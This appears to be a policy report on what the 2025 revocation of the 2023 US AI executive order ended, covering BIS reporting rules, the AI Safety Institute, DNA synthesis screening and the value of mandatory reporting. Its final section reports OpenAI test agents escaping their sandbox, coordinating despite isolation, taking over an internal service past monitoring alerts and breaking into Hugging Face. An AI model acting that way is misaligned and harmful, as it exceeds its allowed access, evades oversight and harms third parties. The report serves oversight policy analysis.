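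How hard an action is to undo depends on its type. An agency can withdraw guidance at any time. A grant condition lasts until the funder changes the terms, and a voluntary agreement lasts until one side leaves it. A final rule is the hardest to undo, because the agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before repealing it. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that agencies must use the same procedure to repeal a rule as they used to issue it.

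If BIS had finalized the quarterly reporting rule in December 2024, the rule would still have been in the Code of Federal Regulations on 21 January 2025, with the DPA as its legal basis. A developer planning a very large run would still have had to send BIS a notice on 15 April, unless the new administration repealed the rule or announced that it would not enforce it. Commerce did something similar in May 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last week and which did not come from the 2023 order. According to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a law firm note, officials were told not to enforce the rule before the formal notice of its repeal had been issued.

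BIS had finalized nothing, so no such step was necessary.

### What happened to each program

| Outcome | Program | Legal basis | Date and event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended by the revocation | Instruction to Commerce to collect reports from AI developers | 2023 order, section 4.2(a) and (b), using the DPA | 20 January 2025 |
| Ended by the revocation | Instruction to propose rules on foreign AI training in US clouds | 2023 order, section 4.2(c) and (d), using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | 20 January 2025 |
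| Ended by another act | Members' seats on the Homeland Security AI board | Homeland Security Act | Department ended all advisory memberships, 20 January 2025 |
| Ended by another act | Budget office memoranda on agencies' use of AI | AI in Government Act of 2020 and the 2023 order | New memoranda replaced them, 3 April 2025 |
| Ended by another act | 2024 framework for screening DNA orders | Conditions on federal research grants | Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025; the White House issued it on 5 November 2026 |
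| Continued | AI Safety Institute | Commerce's own authority over NIST | Became CAISI, 3 June 2025 |
| Continued | Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements | Announced 29 August 2024, still in use in 2025 |
| Continued | NIST's finished guidance on generative AI | NIST's statutory role; voluntary | Published July 2024 |
| Continued | Liability for willfully refusing the January 2024 survey | DPA, sections 705 and 706 | Probably unaffected on 20 January 2025 |
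| Probably continued | National security memorandum on AI | The president's constitutional powers | Signed 24 October 2024, under review from 20 January 2025 |
| Never in force | Quarterly reporting rule | DPA, section 705 | Proposed 11 September 2024 |
| Never in force | Cloud customer rule | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Proposed 29 January 2024 |
| Never in force | NIST guidance on misuse of dual-use models | NIST's statutory role; voluntary | Second draft, 15 January 2025 |

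The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not seem to have formally withdrawn its proposed quarterly reporting rule. It has kept a web page describing the rule as a proposal that "would amend" the survey regulations "under" the 2023 order. With that order revoked, the draft could not sensibly go ahead in that form, though BIS could base a new version on the Defense Production Act alone.

### The AI Safety Institute and its agreements

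Trump did not abolish the AI Safety Institute by revoking the 2023 order. The order did not mention an institute. Commerce had set it up inside NIST, and remained free to keep, change or close it. The institute was easy to mistake for a creation of the order because the Biden administration announced it in the same week, at the start of November 2023, and used it for much of the testing work that Biden had given to NIST.

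On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new center's tasks were still close to the institute's most important ones. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with AI companies, to be their main government contact for testing, and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. He added assessments of foreign AI systems, including possible backdoors, and told the center to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

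The mission statement no longer includes the broader work on AI's effects on society, so people concerned mainly with the dangers in section 4.2 of the 2023 order lost less than the name change suggests.

The testing agreements passed from the institute to CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. Neither company had been legally required to sign, so there was no requirement for Trump to remove. The agreements continued to produce results. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that operates a computer for the user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one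 business day.

An agreement of this kind lets government staff work with the model themselves instead of relying, as the survey did, on the company's account of its tests. But either company could have withdrawn at any time, and a developer that had never signed had no obligations to CAISI.

### Guidance, memoranda and a board

NIST had finished some of the guidance that Biden asked for. In July 2024 it published a profile for generative AI, which lists risks and suggested responses. The profile supplements the general AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had issued in January 2023. Both documents were voluntary before and after the revocation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the general framework, but not to discard it. NIST seems never to have finalized its draft guidance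 on misuse of dual-use models.

The budget office replaced its two memoranda on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. The old ones covered agencies' own use of AI (M-24-10, March 2024) and how they buy it (M-24-18, September 2024). The new ones, M-25-21 and M-25-22, kept more of the old requirements than Trump's language about barriers suggested. Agencies still had to have a chief AI officer, publish lists of their AI uses, and test and assess the riskier systems before using them. Trump's officials merged the Biden-era categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems into one called "high-impact". A 2020 statute required guidance to agencies on AI, so the budget office could not have dropped the subject. The memoranda affect a private company only when it sells AI to the government.

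The Homeland Security AI board was the shortest-lived. The department announced it in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. In November 2024 the department published a set of recommended responsibilities, all voluntary. On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, which would have included the AI board's, in a memo unrelated to AI.

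The fate of the national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 is less clear. Biden had commissioned it in the 2023 order but signed it as a separate directive, so it did not depend on the order. In it, he named the AI Safety Institute as AI companies' main contact for voluntary testing and asked the institute to test, within 180 days, at least two frontier models before their release. Trump's instruction to review Biden's national security memoranda covers this one by date, though he did not name it. In March 2025 he signed *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, but he does not appear to have publicly revoked the AI memorandum. Some decisions about such memoranda stay secret, so it may have ended without an announcement. Ending it would have made little difference to the companies, because it bound only agencies and Lutnick gave CAISI the same role as the companies'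 contact.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Several companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends, then mail the molecule back. Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on site. Most customers are ordinary researchers, but someone trying to build a dangerous virus could also place an order. Screening means comparing each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason for wanting it.

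Biden had included screening in an order on AI because AI may make the other steps in building a biological weapon easier. A June letter from Senator Ossoff's office (2026) to the White House science adviser quotes an open letter in which researchers and executives of AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode". If they do, the difficulty of getting the material will matter more. Screening also works whichever AI model an attacker has used, including a foreign one or one that its developer never tested.

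US guidance on nucleic acid screening had been voluntary since 2010. Under the 2023 order, screening became a condition of research funding, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a journal review. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the screening framework on 29 April 2024. Anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research had to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a Health Department web page. Suppliers signed an attestation that they followed it.

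The grant condition on checking nucleic acid suppliers had not taken effect when Trump revoked the 2023 order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gives the start date as 26 April 2025 and says researchers funded by bodies such as the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department would "likely" have to check their suppliers from then on. That caution was sensible because each agency had to write the condition into its own grants. A notice from Rutgers University gives both 26 and 29 April as the start date.

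The revocation withdrew Biden's instruction to the funding agencies but left the framework and its start date in place. So the condition took effect, at least on paper, 96 days after the order was revoked.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after that start date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. According to the passage Rutgers quotes, OSTP had 90 days to "revise or replace" the framework so that it would take a commonsense approach and encourage comprehensive and "verifiable" screening. OSTP missed the 3 August 2025 deadline by fifteen months.

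Accounts differ on whether the old condition still applied in the meantime. The journal review says that Trump "countermanded" it in May 2025. But the quoted passage does not suspend anything, and an instruction to replace a policy does not normally cancel it before the replacement exists. On 2 October 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) was still warning suppliers about a stricter stage of the 2024 framework, due on 13 October. From that date, suppliers were to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. The senator's letter cites research in which AI tools designed new protein sequences that imitate known dangerous ones, and a screener that looks only for resemblance may miss some of these. Ram noted that the government had promised guidance on the new standard before the deadline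 and had not issued it.

The framework was probably still legally in force but weak in practice. Universities had little reason to spend money complying with a document that their funders had said they would replace, and there is no public sign that any agency withheld a grant over it. Senator Ossoff asked in June 2026, more than 400 days after the May order, whether a new framework existed.

**The policy of November 2026.** The White House issued the replacement, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out how it differs from the framework:

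- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that NIST has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.
- NIST will test the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, which replaces much of the reliance on attestations.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.
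- A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

This policy is clearly stronger than the 2024 framework. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*. His contrast is slightly too sharp, because following the 2024 framework was already a condition of funding, though nobody checked compliance.

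Agencies will also phase the policy in over 340 days, so it takes full effect in October 2027. The 2024 framework would have brought in the 50-nucleotide limit a year earlier, in October 2026, if agencies had enforced it on schedule. It is hard to say whether the policy or the framework would have done more to stop a determined attacker, since the framework would have relied on suppliers' own word.

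Even when complete, the policy will cover only people who take federal research money. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on biosecurity, points out that it does not cover a lone expert with private money. He also worries that a buyer could split an order into short pieces among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the rules for machines apply only to new ones, and that people can modify a pathogen without ordering DNA. Endy doubts that NIST will have enough resources, because it has a great deal to do in a short time and its duties depend on funding that it may not get.

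Many suppliers serve both federally funded and private customers, and some will probably find it simplest to screen everyone. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the size of the American market could spread screening abroad, since foreign suppliers will want to sell to US laboratories. But a company that sells only to private buyers gains nothing by paying to screen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend the duty to screen to all suppliers, and bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would go in that direction. The framework was also weak from the start because a later president can rewrite an executive policy as easily as Trump did, and a statute would fix that.

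### The number of company duties that ended

As far as the public record shows, the revocation ended no legal duty that bound a private company on 20 January 2025.

The only possible exception is that the companies BIS surveyed in January 2024 may still have owed it updates, though this is unlikely. Any such duty came from the DPA and BIS's letter, so it would have ended only if BIS stopped asking. The DNA condition applied to laboratories that took federal money, and it began after the revocation.

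The revocation did spare companies some duties not yet in force, which would have come from the quarterly reporting rule and Biden's part of the cloud customer rule.

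## Does reporting reduce risk when the government cannot stop a model?

Reporting can reduce risk even when the government cannot block a model, if someone who understands the reports can act on them. Biden's scheme only partly met that condition. Under the quarterly reporting rule, BIS would have learned about very large training runs in advance and about how companies guarded their model weights. Companies seldom publish much about either. The rule would have helped BIS much less in judging how dangerous a finished model was.

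Ben Buchanan sometimes described a stronger policy than the one Biden had signed. In January 2024, according to Carrier Management (2024), he said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar", but the order set no such bar. In June he told the Washington AI Network that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop", though he still said it held companies accountable for doing safety tests, which the text did not do. That leaves the simpler claim that reporting to the government makes people safer.

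### How a report could make anyone safer

Reporting can give the government early warning of a dangerous capability. If a developer finds that its new model can talk a novice through a hard step in making a pathogen, it reports the result to BIS. An official who sees why the result matters can pass it to biologists in another agency, who then have a few months to prepare before several companies have similar models. This fails if the developer never runs the test or the official does not understand the result. The warning can also come too late, because the draft rule let a company release a model before its red-team answers were due. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also warned that quarterly reports might miss sudden breakthroughs, and IAPS wanted BIS to be able to ask for reports between the quarterly dates.

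Having to report on security can lead a company to improve it before the government reads the report. The company must write down, for a federal agency, who can copy the model's weights and what would stop a spy. If the answers are embarrassing, the security team has a better case for more money, and the company may fix the problem before it replies. This works less well if the company describes its policies instead of what it actually does. BIS had set no standard of adequate protection and would normally have read the answers without visiting the company.

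The answers also had to reach BIS safely. The draft prescribed email for the notices, but SIIA (2024), a trade association of software and information companies, thought email was unsafe for such material. It pointed out that encrypting an attachment and sending the password separately fails once an intruder can read the inbox. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supported the rule, suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform, so this flaw was easy to fix.

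Reports could also help people outside the company prepare. In the Federal Register, BIS wrote that red-team results would help it decide whether the defense industry needed investment to "counteract the dangerous capabilities identified". If a company reported that its model could break into a common type of server, officials could also tell the server's maker, which could repair the flaw before attackers obtained that model or a similar one. The draft rule did not describe how BIS would pass results to people who could fix such flaws. IAPS proposed that BIS tag reports by subject and forward them, and perhaps act as a clearinghouse for safety information. Trump's June 2026 order sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

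A few years of reports could have given lawmakers facts to work from. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models at all, as an example of what happens without such reports. American officials might have learned which test results were associated with real problems, and Congress could have set its thresholds accordingly. But someone would have had to share the confidential information with a committee, and the next administration would have had to want it.

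Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something that matters to its work is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, so lawyers would have checked a company's answer to BIS more closely than a blog post about safety tests. An executive who had approved a modest account for BIS might also have hesitated to publish a rosier one. The threat of prosecution does little if nobody can show that an answer was false. BIS would seldom have had the evidence, though an employee might. IAPS suggested letting company staff and outside testers report to BIS voluntarily.

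The duty could even have done some harm. Kolt and colleagues warn that an obligation to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The 2023 order's temporary clause created this risk because it covered only tests that a company had chosen to run. Large companies, however, might have felt pressure to test, since few executives would want to tell the government that they had never checked whether their model helps with biological weapons.

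### The case for the duty

Buchanan gave the best defense of the policy in March 2025, a few weeks after he left the White House, in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. Klein complained that Biden's officials expected a transformation within two or three years but had kept almost everything voluntary, asking only for safety data. Buchanan replied that "you have to have some understanding" of a problem before acting on it, and that the administration had been building a foundation, including the AI Safety Institute, for whoever governed next.

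On that view, the survey and the draft rule were meant to teach officials enough to decide whether anyone should have the power to stop a dangerous model, so they shouldn't be judged by whether they would have stopped one in 2025. This is a fair defense, but it implies that the reporting duty had little immediate value and that its eventual value depended on a successor who might not share the plan.

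Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, expect reporting to have broader benefits, such as raising awareness of risks, giving officials a view of the industry, and pushing less cautious developers to spend more on safety because outsiders can check their claims. But their scheme would go further than Biden's. Developers would send commercially sensitive details, such as a model's architecture and training data, only to the government. They would share safety test results and reports of accidents and near misses with the government, independent experts and any rival that shared its own.

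Biden's scheme required reports only to the government. The three topics in his order did not include accidents or near misses, though BIS could have asked about them under the draft rule's open-ended fourth topic. The strongest academic argument for reporting therefore supports a broader scheme than the one Trump revoked.

Industry groups objected more to the burden of reporting than to the principle. CCIA (2024), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, and SIIA both endorsed the government's aims and asked for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted them annually. All three said that BIS's estimate of 333 hours per company was too low, but none offered its own figure. The Chamber listed the staff who would have to contribute, from engineers who run the clusters to those who forecast customers' demand for computing. Even at five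 times BIS's estimate, each company would have spent about 1,700 hours a year, less than one full-time employee works.

Annual reporting would have made the requirement much less useful. A company with enough chips can plan, start and finish a training run of 10^26 operations in well under a year, so BIS might have learned of a run only after the model was on sale.

In a comment for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar criticized the compute threshold but conceded that "knowledge is power" and that the data would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

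### The case that it was worth little

Companies would have reported on their own tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a 2026 Washington Examiner op-ed, says oversight still rests "almost entirely" on what developers choose to disclose, and calls for independent organizations to verify it. Buchanan has moved in the same direction. In May 2026 he and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called in the *New York Times* for mandatory safety audits, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, which attacks the idea as a gift to Anthropic, quotes them as wanting "independent expert bodies overseen by the government" to do the audits. Buchanan may have favored audits all along, but there would be little reason to ask Congress for them if self-reporting had been enough.

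The results would also have been hard to compare. SIIA told BIS that the science of testing for dangerous capabilities was at an early stage, and that the standard benchmarks were imperfect, could be gamed and would probably change. SIIA's industry had an interest in vague questions, but the description was accurate. One developer might test a model on its own for help with pathogens, while another gave its model laboratory software and let biologists work with it for weeks. Comparing their scores would reveal little about which model was more dangerous. Companies had made progress only on the easier problem of counting compute. SIIA said that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had agreed on principles for this since BIS sent its first survey.

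SIIA's comment also gives the best public hint of what BIS asked in January 2024. SIIA did not quote the survey, but it urged BIS to refine "the set of benchmarks collected to assess general performance" and the questions about model evaluations. It also wanted BIS to focus less on a "pause" in development or deployment, and to recognize that outside evaluators seldom decide whether a model is fit for release. BIS therefore probably asked for scores on general benchmarks, results of dangerous-capability tests, the circumstances in which a company would pause, and something about outside evaluators' verdicts. These are sensible questions, but the answers were hard to interpret.

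The Office of Strategic Industries and Economic Security, the BIS office that runs the industrial surveys, would have reviewed the companies' reports. Commerce never said how many of its staff worked on the AI answers or whether any of them had worked in machine learning. CCIA argued that quarterly reporting would burden BIS as well as the companies, because officials would have to review large amounts of material quickly.

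The volume of reporting looks manageable. If 15 companies spent a combined 5,000 hours a year writing reports, and an official could read and question them in a tenth of that time, the work would take one person about three months. The main constraint was expertise, since the same reader would have needed to judge a virology test, an attack on software and a security plan. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but warned that BIS needed sufficient resources and regular contact with other departments.

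The AI Safety Institute had suitable people and was in the same department as BIS. But Congress had let NIST spend at most $10 million on it in 2024, roughly a fourteenth of the estimated cost of one training run at the reporting threshold. There is also no public sign that BIS showed the institute the survey answers. Kolt and colleagues say a government body needs four things to receive such reports: secure systems, technical competence, the resources and authority to respond, and independence. They call the combination a new "muscle" that governments would have to develop.

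The government's capacity to test models did not grow much after the revocation. Industry sources told the *Times* that the Trump administration had "sidelined" CAISI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) describes critics who doubt that the government can still test models after staff cuts. The same doubts apply to a reporting scheme, whoever runs it.

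The order's reporting requirement partly overlapped with the system cards that companies already published, which describe a model's tests and limits. Buchanan pointed out that anyone can read the public reports and hold companies to them. The overlap may have been large for red-team results. But a system card comes out with the model, and it does not list planned training runs or explain who can copy the weights. A developer can also stop publishing cards whenever it likes.

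### Did reporting lead to licensing?

Some opponents of AI regulation worry that a duty to report will become a duty to ask permission. This was a minor theme in 2024. SIIA, CCIA, the Chamber and the Center for Data Innovation did not raise it in their comments to BIS, although SIIA came close when it expressed unease about questions on pausing.

By 2026, mandatory licensing of AI models was a prominent worry inside the White House. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for a clause in the June 2026 order ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order included the clause, although its review of new models was already voluntary. Later that month, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should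 Be Done* (2026) argued that licensing had arrived anyway. It cited the administration's withdrawal of public access to Fable, an Anthropic model, and OpenAI's restriction of GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

That is evidence for the fear, but it does not show that reporting creates a veto. The Brennan Center describes the Fable measure as a federal ban on foreigners using the model. A voluntary process cannot impose a ban, so officials must have used some other power. OpenAI seems to have agreed to a request. In both cases the government acted on what it believed about a model without having a licensing law, and reports inform such beliefs. Reporting is therefore more useful than its critics on the safety side acknowledge, but companies also have some reason to be nervous about what they file.

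### What reporting has achieved in other fields

Kolt and colleagues name aviation, health care and finance as industries with long-standing reporting practices, but they give no figures for the effects of reporting. The best measurements of those effects come from pollution and drinking water, where the public sees the reports.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law requires larger factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released, but it does not limit the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures by factory. By the EPA's count, releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by about 45 percent between 1988 and 1999. Congress also tightened the law on air pollution in those years, so disclosure can't account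 for the whole fall.

Two studies of the stock market isolate its effect better. James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), found that companies named in the first data release lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, in *Information as Regulation* (1997), found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

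The factories estimated their own releases, however. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with EPA air monitor readings and found that, for some chemicals, companies had reported large reductions that did not appear in the readings. BIS had no equivalent of these monitors for checking AI companies' reports. The closest was the AI Safety Institute's testing, which covered only companies that had agreed to it.

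The drinking-water evidence bears more directly on whether reports should be public. Since the late 1990s, US water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report on contaminants, and larger suppliers have had to mail it. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), a study of Massachusetts suppliers, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead estimated that the mailing requirement cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Regulators already received the test results, so most of the improvement probably came from telling customers, which is discouraging for a scheme that would have informed only the regulator.

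Breach-notification laws, which make companies tell people when hackers steal their data, seem to do less. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) that the laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6 percent. The warning arrives after the theft, and the recipient can do little except watch their bank account.

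Aviation is the most hopeful comparison, because its reports are confidential. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976, NASA has run a system to which pilots and controllers voluntarily report errors. NASA removes names from the reports, publishes them, and sends out safety alerts. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report honest mistakes. The system shows how an agency can protect people who report errors and still publish the lessons, though nobody has cleanly separated its effect from everything else that made flying safer.

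Anonymity would be harder to preserve with AI, since there were at most 15 companies and a reader could often guess the developer from the tests, a problem that Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. The other comparisons are also imperfect. A factory can weigh its emissions, but there is no agreed unit for measuring a dangerous capability. Water pollution is common enough for researchers to count violations before and after a reform, whereas a scheme meant to prevent one catastrophe could succeed or fail without producing any statistics. Neighbors can use the figures on a local factory, while the details of how a model helped with a pathogen would mostly interest people who might misuse them.

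### The conditions that decide the value

| Condition | Toxic releases | Drinking water | Aviation reports | 2023 order, by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common standard | Pounds of each chemical | Legal limits, standard tests | None, the reports are narratives | None, the NIST guidance on misuse was a draft |
| Skilled readers | EPA, investors, local groups | State regulators | Experienced pilots and controllers | Some at the AI Safety Institute, unclear at BIS |
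| Route to act | Share sales, local pressure, other pollution laws | Enforcement of the limits | Alerts, new procedures, the regulator's powers | Purchasing, requests to companies, warnings to agencies |
| Publication | By factory | Mailed to customers | Yes, without names | None beyond a sentence on the kinds of information received |

The 2023 order met none of the four conditions in full. It met two in part, the skilled readers and the route to act.

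Critics most often underrate how reporting can influence developers through government purchasing. BIS wrote that it would use the survey answers to work out which models were secure enough for products that national defense relies on. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, said this suggested the survey might affect which models the government buys. A developer that wants defense contracts has a reason to fix what an official dislikes, even if the official cannot block the model. This pressure would have been weak on a company that sold only to consumers.

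Without a common standard or skilled readers, early warning would have been unreliable, because officials could not have told an alarming result from an ordinary one. The questions about security and training plans depended much less on either. A company that tightened access to its weights before replying would have been a little safer whatever BIS did with the reply, and officials need no expertise to read a training schedule. These questions were the most valuable part of the duty, and system cards covered them least.

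Publication would have been the easiest condition to meet. BIS publishes combined findings from surveys of other industries and could have done the same here without naming companies, for example by reporting how many developers had tested whether their models could help with biological weapons and how many had found that they could.

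## What would the reports have shown about the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

If the quarterly reporting rule had been in force in the summer of 2026, Commerce would not have learned from it that OpenAI's agents were breaking into other organizations' systems, because OpenAI did not know at the time. The rule would have been more useful for two model launches, xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Before each launch, Commerce would have had the developer's security arrangements on file, though perhaps not its test results.

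If BIS had finalized its draft unchanged by the end of 2024 and had always sent its questions a week after each quarterly notice, developers would have owed answers on 21 February, 22 May, 21 August and 21 November each year.

| Case | Date | Answers due under the rule | What came out in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Released 9 July 2025 | 21 August 2025 | Model card dated 20 August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited access from 7 April 2026 | 21 February or 22 May 2026, depending on when the tests ended | System card on 7 April 2026, after talks with US officials |
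| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 21 August or 21 November 2026, depending on what BIS asked | OpenAI told Australia on 10 September 2026 |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 21 August 2026 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI its own role on 21 July |

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at rival companies criticized it publicly, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published no results until a short model card appeared six weeks after the launch.

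The rule would have covered xAI for both its model and its hardware. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4's training compute was five times the threshold, and xAI's Memphis cluster was well above the threshold for hardware. The cluster would have brought xAI under the rule even if the company had argued that Grok 4 was only a modest amount of extra training on top of Grok 3.

xAI's notice of 15 January 2025 would have covered its plans up to 15 July, including the rest of Grok 4's training. By 21 February, xAI would have told BIS who could copy its model weights and how it protected them, with an update by 22 May. The company published little about either subject, so this is the clearest gain in any of the four cases.

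The test results would have come too late. In May, xAI would have had to hand over only the results it already had. Its answers on the finished model would have been due on 21 August, a day after the model card became public. BIS might still have received fuller answers, because it could have sent back incomplete ones. If xAI had skipped a test, BIS could have required it to say so.

Commerce could not have delayed the launch, but another department might have used xAI's reports. On 14 July 2025, five days after the release, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Under the rule, BIS would by then have held two sets of answers about xAI's security. Without it, the government had no assured source of this information, since OpenAI and Anthropic were the only large developers that had announced testing agreements with CAISI.

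### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to a limited group of organizations, many of which build or maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It published a system card the same day and said it had been discussing the model's cyber abilities with US officials.

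It is less certain that the rule would have covered this model. Anthropic knows how much compute it used to train Mythos Preview but has not published the figure. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4, released almost a year earlier, included the threshold, so Mythos Preview probably exceeded it.

The date BIS received the cyber results would have depended on when Anthropic ran the tests. Any results Anthropic had by 21 February would have reached BIS more than six weeks before the announcement, but later results could have arrived as late as 22 May, more than six weeks after it. The later date is more likely for the most important results, because developers usually do much of their testing on nearly finished models.

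Those results would still have been useful in May, because Anthropic was withholding the model from general release. Officials would have had time to prepare before other developers, some of them less careful, had models with the same abilities. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to the early warning that the rule's supporters hoped for.

The government seems to have had much of this information anyway, since Anthropic volunteered it. But nothing required Anthropic to talk to officials or restrict the model. Another developer with the same results could have sold access to everyone on 7 April, and the rule would only have required it to answer BIS's questions by 22 May.

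### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and the test environment was supposed to have no uncontrolled access to the internet. Agents escaped that environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

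METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days to examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack.

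OpenAI published its own chronology in a technical report on 26 August. Set against the rule's calendar, it looks like this.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | | Notice of runs planned up to 15 October |
| 22 May | | Answers on plans, security and tests |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
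| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the tests continue | Nothing |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service; tests resume on 7 July | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 15 July | | Notice of runs planned up to 15 January 2027 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible | Nothing |
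| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds the connection, tells Hugging Face and discloses it publicly | Nothing |
| 21 August | | Answers to questions sent on 22 July |

All the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw came in the three months between one set of answers and the next. OpenAI would have emailed BIS a list of its planned training runs on 15 July, two days after the intrusion ended, without knowing that its agents had just attacked another company.

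The answers of 22 May would have put OpenAI's security measures on record seven weeks before the accident, but they would probably have been reassuring. OpenAI's August report still describes the test environment as secure before the incident, and the controls as reflecting the company's understanding of the threat at the time. The draft rule's question was also wrong for this case. It was about how a company protected training "against sophisticated threats", which suggests attacks by outsiders, but here the models themselves were trying to get out. A reader with experience in computer security might have asked which services the test environment shared with the rest of OpenAI's systems, since the weakness was there. BIS could have sent such a question and had a reply within seven days.

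A duty to report incidents promptly, which the draft did not contain, might have changed more. OpenAI staff knew on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, but the company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication. A company that has not recognized an event as serious might not report it, even if the law requires it to.

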